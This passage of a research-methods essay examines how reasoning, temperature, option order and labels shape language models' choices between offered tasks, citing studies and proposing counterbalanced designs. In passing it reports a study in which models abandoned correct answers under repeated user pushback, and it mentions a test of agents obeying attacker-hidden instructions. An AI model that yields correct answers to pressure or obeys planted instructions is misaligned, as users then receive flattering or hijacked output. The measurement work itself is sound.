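Suppose a model's reasoning about the translation offer favours the translation in 60 percent of replies and the sorting task in the other 40 percent. The model then names the favoured task with a probability of 99 percent. Its overall probability of choosing the translation is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 60 percent. Although the last token is almost certain in every reply, two replies to the same prompt will disagree 48 percent of the time. Only 0.01 of the total variance of 0.24 comes from drawing the last token, and the rest comes from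 which reasoning the model happened to write.

Real models can be far more certain than this at the last step. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a study by Bahuguna that sampled repeated answers to hard science questions. Even when a reply disagreed with the majority, the model typically favored that reply's answer by 20.5 in log-odds, or several hundred million to one.

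Temperature affects every token of the reasoning, so the two-option formula no longer predicts how the choice rate will change. For example, the reasoning might open in one of four ways, with only the opening and the final answer varying for simplicity. One opening has a 40 percent probability and leads to the sorting task. The other three have a 20 percent probability each and all lead to the translation.

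| Temperature | Translation, immediate answer | Translation, reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Both models choose the translation 60 percent of the time at T = 1. Lowering the temperature makes the model that answers immediately choose the translation more often, as the formula predicts. But the model that reasons first comes to prefer the sorting task, because its most probable opening leads there. With real reasoning, many different texts can lead to each answer, so the rate at T = 1 doesn't show which option a model would choose at T = 0.

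A model's final answer can also differ from the one its reasoning supports. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes experiments in which users repeatedly disputed a model's correct answers until the model changed them. When Qwen3-32B first changed its answer, its reasoning still supported the correct one in about half of cases. A single offer without repeated pressure should produce fewer such mismatches, but the probability of an answer given the reasoning, P(a | r), isn't guaranteed to be close to 0 or 1.

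### When the reasoning settles the answer

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how a model's uncertainty about its answer changes as it reasons through 100 problems in mathematics, science, coding and logic. After each reasoning step, they prompted the model for an answer and calculated that answer's entropy, which is zero when the model is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

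Uncertainty stayed high for a while and then dropped abruptly. In the three models tested, the drop came 30 to 34 percent of the way through the reasoning on easy problems and 52 to 56 percent of the way through on hard ones. Fewer than 20 percent of the answers before the drop were correct, compared with more than 60 percent after it. The models often kept writing for another 30 percent or more of the total length after they had found the right answer. The published average aligns the runs at their steepest falls, which makes the drop look sharper, but Xu and colleagues report the same pattern in individual runs.

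Those problems have right answers. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examines whether a model complies with a request or refuses it, a decision closer to accepting an offer. The researchers kept the start of a model's reasoning and had the model continue from that point several times. When they kept the first 20 percent, the variance in the outcome was below 0.2, which they describe as near zero, and it fell further as they kept more. Models made the same decision with and without reasoning on 70 to 97 percent of the prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

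If choices between tasks settle this early, a few tokens near the start determine most of those choices, and temperature affects the choice rate mainly through those tokens. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make choices steadier. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to reason past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate.

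### Choosing with a prescribed probability

It is hard to judge whether a choice rate is too extreme without knowing what it should be. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) therefore told models what probabilities to use, for example to choose J with probability 1/4 and F with probability 3/4. The prescribed probability for the named letter (J in this example) took nine values from 1 to 99 percent. For each value, Foster wrote 12 versions of the prompt, combining three pairs of letters, both assignments of the letters and both orders.

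Foster tested six models. Three were open-weight (Qwen3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), and he ran these both with and without reasoning at T = 1. The other three were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), and he ran these only with reasoning. He started a new conversation for each decision. Each open-weight model made 480 decisions for each probability, and each commercial model made 120.

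The table shows how often two of the models chose the named letter. The last row gives the average distance from the prescribed probability, in percentage points.

| Prescribed | Qwen3.8, immediate | Qwen3.8, reasoned | Nemotron, immediate | Nemotron, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 0% | 65% | 2% |
| 25% | 21% | 0% | 69% | 2% |
| 33% | 31% | 0% | 71% | 4% |
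| 50% | 66% | 77% | 81% | 90% |
| 67% | 89% | 100% | 89% | 99% |
| 75% | 89% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| 90% | 89% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 99% | 97% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| **Mean error** | **9.1** | **18.4** | **29.8** | **18.7** |

Without reasoning, Qwen3.8 loosely followed the prescribed probabilities. With reasoning, it chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 decisions where the probabilities were unequal, and its mean error doubled. Among the commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also always chose the more likely letter, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 decisions.

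Reasoning didn't make every model less accurate. Nemotron's immediate answers favoured the named letter even when the instruction gave it a probability of 1 percent. With reasoning, its answers were much more deterministic but favoured the more likely letter, and its mean error fell from about 30 points to 19. Gemma 4 chose the more likely letter every time with or without reasoning, so reasoning could make its choices less random only when the probability was 50 percent. A model that always picks the more likely letter has a mean error of at least 15.4 points, and with reasoning all six models had mean errors between 15.5 and 18.7 points.

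Keyword searches of the reasoning suggest that about 65 percent of Gemma 4's replies included the result of an imagined draw, such as a die roll, and that about 68 percent of Qwen3.8's included a statement that the model can't produce a random outcome. Despite the imagined draws, Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter when the probabilities were unequal. The model has to predict the result of an imagined draw just as it predicts other text, and it seems to have predicted the more likely result every time.

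Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether and how to use it. They used it in nearly every decision, usually choosing the named letter if the number was below the prescribed probability. Mean error fell to 1.4 points for Qwen3.8 and 1.0 for Nemotron, and the commercial models had errors of 2.1 to 3.0 points. Even a model that followed the probabilities perfectly would show errors by chance, of about 1.3 points for the open-weight models and 2.5 for the commercial ones, so these results are close to perfect.

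The tool's success fits the sum over reasoning paths. With the tool, each piece of reasoning contained a number that almost determined the answer, and these numbers varied between replies in the right proportions. Without it, nearly all the reasoning led to the same letter. The models could follow the instruction, but sampling tokens at T = 1 did not provide the randomness they needed.

A record of past choices helped much less. In this version, each model made ten decisions in a row and could see its earlier ones. When told to choose equally, five of the six models chose the named letter 49 to 55 percent of the time, but they did so by switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected from independent choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while only about 12 would by chance. Researchers who repeat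 an offer within one conversation therefore can't treat the replies as independent samples, because the model may be choosing to even out its earlier answers.

### Do repeated replies agree more often?

Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes answers more alike on ordinary test questions, which are a more typical task than following an instruction about probabilities. The study used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Both have a switch that turns reasoning on or off without changing the parameters. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five tests, eight times per problem, at a temperature of 0.6.

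A model that reasons can repeat the same mistake consistently. Correct answers agree with each other by definition, so Althoubi calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons (two models on five tests). For the larger model on MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options, it rose from 59 to 77 percent. On a set of open-ended mathematics problems, the same model produced 542 different answers without reasoning and 334 with it. Reasoning also left fewer problems wrong, which could have distorted the comparison, but the result was the same in all nine comparisons that had enough problems with repeated errors both with and without reasoning.

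Other studies have found that reasoning makes whole replies less consistent. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) tests whether agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material they read. For three families of open-weight models, two runs of the same task agreed in 90 to 99 percent of cases without reasoning and in 65 to 94 percent with it. In *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025), models answered the same medical questions about images three times at a temperature of 0.8. Turning on reasoning lowered the consistency of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 8.8 percent and that of Seed1.5-VL by 0.8 percent.

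These findings are compatible. If a model answering immediately picks one of two options 60 percent of the time, two replies agree only 52 percent of the time, which leaves plenty of room for reasoning to raise agreement. If it picks that option 98 percent of the time, replies already agree 96 percent of the time, and reasoning mostly adds opportunities to diverge. Gemini 2.5 Flash fits this explanation in the study of hidden instructions, where its agreement rose slightly from only 77 percent without reasoning to 81 percent with it. Its result on the medical questions shows that the effect also depends on the task.

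Steadiness also depends on the method of reasoning. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4.1 Nano 30 times with each of ten methods on six sets of tasks. On their standardized measure of variation between runs, scores varied less with step-by-step reasoning than with answering directly (2.7 against 3.9). They varied most (8.1) with a method that takes a vote among several reasoned answers, which is surprising because voting should average out some of the noise.

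Potatmitis and colleagues also found about as much variation at T = 0 as at T = 0.7 and concluded that token sampling was not the main cause. That conclusion may be too strong, because batching can also make long replies diverge at T = 0.

Newer agents still vary between runs. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed each sample of financial data three times and reached a yes-or-no conclusion each time. With three commercial models, all three conclusions matched for 70 to 85 percent of the samples, compared with only 15 to 45 percent for Qwen3-32B. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) reports that 16 reasoned answers to the same question all agreed for only 457 of 1,000 questions. Neither result includes a comparison without reasoning, so they show that reasoned answers can vary a lot, but not whether reasoning makes choices steadier.

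Studies that compare answers given with and without reasoning often change the prompt's wording too. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of models' preferences between states of the world, ends its prompts with a request to reply with only "A" or "B" when reasoning is off. When reasoning is on, the prompts tell the model to take its time and reason through the question. Foster's prompts differ in a similar way. The change in wording could therefore cause some of the measured effect. Turning reasoning on or off with a switch like Althoubi's, while keeping the prompt the same, gives a cleaner comparison.

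### Position bias on knowledge tests

The strongest claim that reasoning makes models less sensitive to the prompt comes from Li and colleagues, who tested models from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. They moved the correct answers to MMLU questions between letters and measured bias as the difference between a model's accuracy at its best and worst letters.

The table gives this difference in percentage points for English questions. The models answered either immediately or after being told to think step by step, with either no worked examples or five.

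| Model | Immediate, no examples | Reasoned, no examples | Immediate, five examples | Reasoned, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
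| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |
| **Average** | **8.0** | **3.5** | **14.5** | **2.9** |

Reasoning reduced bias in all five Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4, both without examples and with five examples. The main exception is GPT-5.2, whose bias did not change without examples and rose from 2.2 to 8.1 points with five. Reasoning also made DeepSeek-V3.2 slightly more biased without examples.

The difference was much larger in some other languages. With step-by-step reasoning and no examples, it was 29.5 points for Qwen3 32B in Arabic and 27.5 for Qwen3 30B in Japanese, compared with about 3 points for each model in English. The published results for these languages don't include immediate answers, so reasoning may still have reduced a bias that was even larger without it.

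All of these models ran without their built-in reasoning mode, which produces much longer reasoning than a request to think step by step. Li and colleagues tested that mode separately, on only the two DeepSeek models, and concluded that models using it are "nearly immune" to position bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 became less biased, but DeepSeek-V4 had little bias to begin with, so it could not improve much. This is encouraging evidence about one model, but too little to support a claim about reasoning models in general. The experiments also ran at T = 0, so they don't measure how much repeated samples would vary.

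### From right answers to preferences

Reasoning can make accuracy depend less on which letter is correct simply by helping the model solve more questions. Suppose a model can solve 88 percent of the questions and picks A on the rest. Its accuracy is 100 percent when A is always correct and 88 percent when another letter is, a difference of 12 points. If reasoning lets it solve 97 percent, the difference falls to 3 points, even though the model still picks A on every question it can't solve.

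Althoubi's results suggest that something like this happens. With reasoning, the share of problems that a model usually got wrong fell by a factor of 2.7, while the wrong answers became more alike. A choice between two acceptable tasks resembles the problems that the model still usually got wrong, because reasoning can't find a correct answer there either. Buchanan and Foster argue on similar grounds that a model can reason well and still have no stable preferences.

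Reasoning may still help when the prompt contains a good reason to choose one option, such as the prescribed probability in Foster's task. When the named letter had a probability of 25 percent and Nemotron answered immediately, it chose that letter 48 percent of the time if it came first and 90 percent if it came second. With reasoning, the rates were 0.4 and 3.3 percent, so the order effect fell from 42 points to about 3. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found smaller position effects in reasoning models, although they compared different models.

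The results are mixed at a prescribed probability of 50 percent, where the instruction favours neither letter. The table shows how often each open-weight model chose the named letter in each position.

| Model | Immediate, named letter first | Immediate, named letter second | Reasoned, named letter first | Reasoned, named letter second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 77% | 56% | 75% | 78% |
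| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 66% | 96% | 84% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 97% | 45% | 95% |

Reasoning removed nearly all of the order effect in Qwen3.8 and reduced it in Nemotron, but slightly increased it in Gemma 4, from 44 points to 49. When the same models played a game, reasoning increased how often Nemotron picked the first-listed action, from 50 to 82 percent of choices, and decreased how often Gemma 4 did, from 78 to 66 percent.

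Low variation between repeats is therefore poor evidence that a model is insensitive to the prompt. When the named letter was listed second, Gemma 4 chose it in 95 percent of its reasoned answers, and two replies agreed about 90 percent of the time. The rate fell to 45 percent when the letter was listed first. A researcher who always listed it second could therefore mistake an effect of order for a strong, stable preference.

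## What does an accept rate near one half mean?

Listing each option first in half the prompts guards against that mistake, but it creates another problem. A model that always picks the first option will then take every offer exactly 50 percent of the time, as if it had no preference. At least four explanations fit a model that takes the translation in about half of its replies:

- The model is indifferent. Neither task has an advantage, but a slightly better version of either one would.
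- The model's choice varies from reply to reply, for reasons that have little to do with the tasks.
- The model always picks the same position or label, and counterbalancing cancels the effect.
- The model prefers one task, but a stronger position effect masks the preference.

The position effect can mask any preference that is weak compared with it. Suppose the preference for the translation, d, is 1 in log-odds and the position effect, p, is 5. Without the position effect, the model would choose the translation 73 percent of the time. With it, the model chooses the translation 99.8 percent of the time when it comes first and 1.8 percent when it comes second, for an average of 51 percent.

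The explanations can also overlap. Many models choose "Equal" or "Depends" when a menu allows it, as in *Mind the Gap*, but in a forced choice even an indifferent model has to name an option. It could pick at random or always name the first. The pattern of answers alone therefore can't show whether a model is indifferent.

### Models that give the same letter in both orders

Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, 40 times each, and swapped the option labels in half the prompts. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so its accept rate was exactly 50 percent. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, chose one side of that dilemma 93 percent of the time.

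The researchers counted a dilemma as locked if the letter a model chose most often was the same before and after the swap. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 9. Because the definition uses the letter, it doesn't show whether the label or the position caused the locking.

Some locks will appear by chance. If a model's answers were coin tosses, a set of 20 replies would have a majority letter 82 percent of the time, and when two sets both had one, the letters would match half the time. The model would therefore appear locked on 34 percent of the dilemmas, or about 6 of the 18. DeepSeek and Opus were locked on more dilemmas than chance would easily explain, but Sonnet's result could be chance.

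Averaging over all the dilemmas made Opus look less committed than it was on some of them. On the seven dilemmas where it wasn't locked, its choice rate was on average 31 points from 50 percent, or a split of 81 to 19. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, leaving out the pairs where option order decided the choice changed the share of choices going to model-written text by 14.5 points on average, and by as much as 42.4. An overall rate near 50 percent can therefore combine clear preferences on some pairs with position effects on the rest.

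The number of locks also depended on how the researchers accessed the model. Opus was locked on 11 dilemmas when they used a command-line program available to Anthropic's subscribers, on 7 when they sent the same dilemmas directly to the model's programming interface, and on 4 when they also enabled reasoning. Won and colleagues say the lock weakens as the setup permits more reasoning, but reasoning was off in the first two setups, and Opus used it in only 18 percent of its replies in the third. The command-line program's hidden instructions may explain part of the difference, because adding general instructions for an AI agent to the direct requests shifted Opus's choice rates by 17 points on average.

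### Do order effects express indifference?

A model might always give the same letter because it has no preference between the options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues argue for this in *Utility Engineering* (2025), using forced choices between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They usually sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, then swapped the two outcomes and combined the choices from both orders.

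They used these choices to fit a utility model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is one half when the two averages are equal and approaches one as x's average rises further above the other.

Suppose a model choosing between outcomes x and y always answers "A", regardless of which outcome is listed first. A researcher who only listed x first would record a 100 percent preference for x, and the fit would place x far above y. Combining both orders gives 50 percent, so the fit gives the two outcomes equal scores. If the model has no real preference between them, this should also help predict its choices between other pairs.

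Mazeika and colleagues tested this on comparisons they had left out of the fit. Across a wide range of models, the utilities predicted these comparisons markedly better when the researchers had averaged the two orders.

They also give an example in which GPT-4o chose between money and a car. When the amount was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders, so the order decided its choice. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. In a sample of choices where the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Order effects were rarer in larger models, which had clearer preferences.

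Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have learned to express indifference by always picking the same letter. The results add to the evidence that order matters most when the preference is weak. Buchanan and Foster similarly concluded that, in their twelve models, changes in presentation altered the strength of a preference more than its direction, and affected the choices only when the model was close to indifferent.

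But an ordinary position effect would produce the same results even if choosing "A" expressed nothing. Whenever the position effect is stronger than the preference, the order of the options determines which answer is more likely. Averaging both orders would then improve the fit because it keeps the bias from being mistaken for a preference. The improved fit therefore doesn't show that models answer "A" to report indifference.

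The car example has a similar problem. Suppose GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $4,000, an amount the example doesn't include. It couldn't be exactly indifferent between the car and both amounts unless it was also indifferent between $3,000 and $4,000. If it answered "A" in both orders across a wide range of amounts, that would be evidence of a position effect that overrides small preferences, while a very narrow range would look more like tie-breaking. The price premiums that Buecheler and colleagues measured suggest that models differ in this respect, since a small premium cancelled the advantage of coming first for some models but not for others.

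### When order overrides a preference

*Fragile Preferences* distinguishes tie-breaking from distortion. In tie-breaking, a model has no preference between the options and chooses by position. In distortion, position makes the model choose an option that it would otherwise rank lower. Tie-breaking is relatively harmless because the model ranks neither option below the other, but distortion can leave a user with the worse option.

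To tell them apart, the researchers define three kinds of preference between options a and b, based on the share of choices that go to a when both orders appear equally often.

| Kind of preference | Share for a at T = 0 | Share for a at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for a | About 100% | Above 50% |
| Fragile preference for a | About 50% | Above 50% |
| Indifference | About 50% | Exactly 50% |

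They illustrate a fragile preference with two options, a with a utility of 5 and b with a utility of 5.1. Whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At T = 0, a wins by 5.2 to 5.1 when it comes first, and b wins by 5.3 to 5 when it comes first. The model always picks the first option, so it picks each option 50 percent of the time across the two orders, even though it prefers b.

To represent a higher temperature, the example adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's utility. Option b now wins 37.5 percent of the time when a comes first and 87.5 percent when b comes first. Its average is 62.5 percent, so the preference for b becomes visible.

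The researchers looked for such preferences in choices between paint colours for a child's room. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on one pair of colours in each of four quality tiers, which gave 12 cases. For each case they deliberately selected two colours that were close in quality, with neither consistently preferred. At T = 0, the models picked the option in the same position at least 98 percent of the time in every case.

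At T = 1, with 600 replies per case, one colour had a statistically significant lead in 8 of the 12 cases. The largest lead was Llama 3 8B's preference for hot pink over burgundy, at 65 percent. In a second test, with résumés, the researchers found a significant preference in 5 of 12 pairs.

Five of the eight significant leads for colours were small, at 54 to 56 percent. The published p-values for the colours match a one-sided test, which can detect a lead in only one direction. Seven leads would remain significant with a two-sided test. Three of the leads are much too large to be chance under either test, which is good evidence that order can override a real preference. It is unclear how often this happens with ordinary offers, because the researchers chose pairs that were especially likely to show order effects.

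The other four cases don't establish indifference. In one of them, GPT-4o mini picked the first colour in 98 of 100 replies at T = 1. A model that picks the first option that often can't pick either colour more than 52 percent of the time, averaged over both orders, however strongly it would prefer that colour without the position effect. Raising the temperature to 1 therefore reveals a masked preference only if the position effect is then weak enough for the preference to affect the choices.

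All three models date from 2024. The researchers found equally strong position effects in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, which picked the favoured position 84 to 98 percent of the time at T = 1. But they tested for fragile preferences only in the older models, so the test doesn't show how often order overrides a preference in current models.

### A game where one half is the expected rate

Foster tested newer models in a game where choosing each action half the time would be the right strategy. These were the same six models he had asked to follow stated probabilities. In asymmetric matching pennies, as the game is called, two players, Row and Column, each choose an action without seeing the other's choice. Row does better when the actions match, and Column does better when they don't. The table shows one version of the prizes, which were hypothetical.

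| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | Row gets $200, $400 or $800; Column gets $100 | Row gets $100; Column gets $200 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | Row gets $100; Column gets $200 | Row gets $200; Column gets $100 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top exactly half the time, whatever its largest prize is. If Row played Top more often, Column could profit by always playing Right, and if Row played it less often, by always playing Left. A model that played the equilibrium strategy would therefore have an accept rate of 50 percent for Top.

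When the largest prize is $200, the game is symmetric, so the payoffs give Row no reason to favour either action. A larger prize makes Top more attractive. If the prize is $400 and Column is equally likely to play Left or Right, Top earns $250 on average and Bottom earns $150.

The prompts labeled the actions with letters instead of names such as Top and Left. For each game and role, Foster wrote 12 versions of the prompt, balancing letters and listing order as in his test of stated probabilities. Each open-weight model gave 40 valid replies to each version at T = 1. The table shows how often these models chose Top when playing as Row, averaged over the letters and rounded to whole numbers.

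| Model and answer | $200 prize, Top first | $200 prize, Top second | $400 prize, Top first | $400 prize, Top second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, immediate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, immediate | 86% | 12% | 66% | 68% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, immediate | 56% | 47% | 53% | 55% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoned | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoned | 100% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
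| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, reasoned | 100% | 0% | 100% | 91% |

When answering immediately, Gemma 4 always picked whichever action came first, so its rate of choosing Top averaged exactly 50 percent at both the $200 and $400 prizes. At $800, it chose Top 85 percent of the time even when Top came second, which raised its overall rate to 92 percent. The increase from $200 to $400 probably also made Top more attractive, but not enough to overcome the position effect.

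### Letter effects that order doesn't reveal

Nemotron's immediate answers look much more like real mixing, but they depended strongly on the letter given to each action. At the $200 prize, the model chose Top 22.5 percent of the time when Top was labeled W and 77.5 percent when it was labeled Z. It chose Top 56 percent of the time when Top came first and 47 percent when it came second. Comparing the two orders would miss the effect of the letter because each letter appeared equally often in each position.

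The letter effects were also large across all the games. With immediate answers, Nemotron chose an action 48 points more often when its label was Z than when it was W. Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 points less often when its label was J than when it was F. Foster tested whether the 12 versions could share a single choice probability. For immediate answers at the two larger prizes, the test rejected a single probability in 35 of 36 combinations of model, role, prize and overall stakes.

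Nemotron's choices did vary within each of the four versions that used the letters J and F, where it chose Top between 40 and 60 percent of the time at the $200 prize. Its answers also barely changed with the payoffs. Over all 12 versions, it chose Top 52 percent of the time at $200, 54 percent at $400 and 53 percent at $800. An indifferent player would have chosen Top more often as the prize rose. Nemotron's immediate answers are therefore better evidence that its choices vary regardless of the options than that it is indifferent between them.

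### Order effects after reasoning

With reasoning, order mattered mainly where the payoffs gave the model no reason to prefer one action over another. In the symmetric game, including versions with smaller and larger stakes, each open-weight model gave 1,440 reasoned replies as Row. Gemma 4 always chose whichever action came first, while Nemotron made only two exceptions and Qwen3.8 only eight. The three commercial models each chose the first action in 348 to 355 of 360 replies.

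Once the prize for Top rose to $400, the open-weight models chose it nearly every time, whether it was listed first or second. This result, from current models, is the best evidence so far that order effects can be a way of breaking ties. Gemini 3.8 Flash was less consistent, choosing Top at that prize in 73 percent of replies when Top was listed first and 50 percent when it was listed second. Foster's test across the 12 versions didn't detect this difference because it had only ten replies per version, but comparing the two orders directly suggests the difference is unlikely to be chance.

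The models' written reasoning gives some further support for tie-breaking. In games with the stakes shown above, 41 percent of Gemma 4's reasoned replies as Row contained a form of the word "arbitrary" when the prize was $200, compared with 2 percent when it was $400. But the word is not a reliable sign of indifference, because it appeared in 76 percent of Qwen3.8's replies at $400, and Qwen3.8 chose Top in almost all of them.

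Nemotron was an exception when it played as Column. Even with reasoning, it picked the first-listed action in 95.5 percent of its replies, so it still chose Left about 47 percent of the time when Row's prize was $400 or $800. The other five models mostly chose Right in these games, which is the better choice if Row is likely to go for the large prize.

Nemotron may have treated Row as equally likely to play Top or Bottom. Column would then earn $150 on average from either action, and Nemotron would be breaking a tie here too. About 90 percent of its replies in these games contained a form of the word "arbitrary", but more than 80 percent of Qwen3.8's did too, so this explanation is only a guess.

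### Telling the explanations apart

Comparing the accept rates for each option order shows whether an average of 50 percent comes from opposite choices in the two orders. Comparing the rates between labels would have revealed Nemotron's preference for Z over W. Repeating the same prompt shows whether the model's choice varies between runs.

Neither check separates tie-breaking from a masked preference, because both can produce rates near 100 percent and zero. Improving the second option until it wins can separate them. In the example from *Fragile Preferences*, b has a utility of 5.1, a has a utility of 5 and coming first adds 0.2. At T = 0, b needs an improvement of more than 0.1 to win from second place, while a needs more than 0.3. Half the difference between these amounts is the preference for b, 0.1, and half their sum is the bonus for coming first, 0.2.

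If both options needed the same improvement, the model would be indifferent between them. If a tiny improvement to either one were enough, position would only be breaking ties. This calculation requires improvements on a common scale, such as money. Shortening a letter to translate is harder to compare with shortening a list of words to sort. Gemma 4's unchanged choices at $200 and $400 also show why researchers should try several sizes of improvement before concluding that a model ignores the options.

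The table shows what each explanation predicts for the translation offer at T = 1, assuming any position effect favours the first option.

| Explanation | Rate in each order | Repeats of one version | Small improvement to the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is indifferent | Near 50% in both, or near 100% first and 0% second if position breaks ties | Disagree about half the time, or nearly always agree if position breaks ties | The rate rises in both orders, or reaches nearly 100% in both if position breaks ties |
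| The choice varies regardless of the tasks | Near 50% in both | Disagree about half the time | Almost no change |
| The model always picks the first position | Near 100% first and 0% second | Nearly always agree | No change, and a large improvement makes no difference either |
| A position effect masks a preference | Near 100% first and 0% second, but slightly less extreme when the preferred task comes second | Usually agree | Little change until the improvement outweighs the position effect, which takes less if the translation is the preferred task |

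## How should order, labels and wording be balanced?

To tell those explanations apart, a researcher needs replies for every order and every label, and so has to choose the prompt versions before collecting data. Counterbalancing means showing each option equally often in each position and under each label. For the translation offer, two versions are enough: "A: translate, B: sort" and "A: sort, B: translate". Each task then gets the first position and the letter A equally often. Separating the effect of position from the effect of the letter requires all four combinations of task order and label assignment.

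Crossing five wordings with the four combinations of order and letter makes 20 prompts, and ten replies to each make 200 replies for a single offer. A smaller design pairs each of four wordings with a different combination. The average over those four prompts is still balanced for order and letter, but a difference between any two prompts could come from the wording, the order or the letter.

### More than two options

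K options have K! possible orders, which is 24 for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten. Rotating the options requires only K orders. For W, X, Y and Z, these are WXYZ, ZWXY, YZWX and XYZW, which put each option in each position once. Any set of K orders with this property is a Latin square.

Rotation puts X directly after W in three of the four orders, so if X looks better next to W, rotation won't cancel the advantage. The orders WXZY, XYWZ, YZXW and ZWYX also form a Latin square, in which each option directly follows every other option exactly once. Such a square exists for any even number of options, while an odd number usually needs twice as many orders as options.

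With more than two options, using one order and its reverse doesn't balance their positions. In WXYZ and ZYXW, for example, X and Y are always in the middle. Ok and colleagues show that this pair cancels a preference that rises or falls steadily from the first position to the last, but not a preference for the outer positions over the inner ones. In their four-option tests, about half of a typical model's letter preference remained.

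The table gives the number of versions for one wording when labels vary as well.

| Design | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations, letters in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| All orders, letters in alphabetical order | 2 | 24 | 3,628,800 |
| Rotations of the options crossed with rotations of the labels | 4 | 16 | 100 |
| All orders crossed with all label assignments | 4 | 576 | 13 trillion |
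| Two interlocking Latin squares | none exists | 4 | 10 |

The last design uses one Latin square for the options and another for the labels, chosen so that each option gets each label once. With three options it needs three prompts:

- A: W, B: X, C: Y
- C: X, A: Y, B: W
- B: Y, C: W, A: X

It works for every number of options except two and six. It balances position and label separately, but it can't detect a model that favours "A" only when "A" comes first. The 16 or 100 versions in the third row can detect this, because every option appears in every combination of position and label.

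With K options, K orders are enough to balance an average, but they miss some of the choices that depend on order. Ok and colleagues ran eight open-weight models on four benchmarks with all 24 orders of four options. The chosen option changed at least once on 38 percent of questions across the four rotations and on 47 percent across all 24 orders. For about one in ten of the questions with a stable answer across the rotations, the answer changed in another balanced set of four orders.

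### Exact balance or random assignment

Many studies randomize the order of the options for each prompt, which balances the order only on average. Suppose a model always picks the first option and a researcher collects 20 replies. The accept rate is exactly 50 percent if each order is used ten times. If a coin toss decides the order for each prompt, the accept option comes first exactly ten times in only 18 percent of experiments. The accept rate can then come out at 30 or 70 percent, even though the model has not changed.

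Compared with exact balance, assigning the order at random adds (p₁ − p₂)²/(4n) to the variance of the accept rate, where p₁ and p₂ are the choice probabilities in the two orders and n is the number of replies. The added variance is zero when order has no effect. For a model that chooses the translation 98 percent of the time when it comes first and 12 percent when it comes second, the standard error with 20 replies is 5.5 points under exact balance and 11.1 under random assignment. The random design would need about four times as many replies to be as precise.

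A researcher who has already randomized the order can recover most of the loss by calculating the rate for each order and averaging the two rates equally. The same calculation helps when a model gives more invalid replies in one order, which unbalances even an exactly balanced design.

It still helps to randomize when each prompt is sent. If all the translation-first prompts go out before the others and the company updates the model in between, any change the update causes will look like an order effect. The safest plan is to fix the number of replies for each version and shuffle the prompts before sending them.

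### What averaging does not repair

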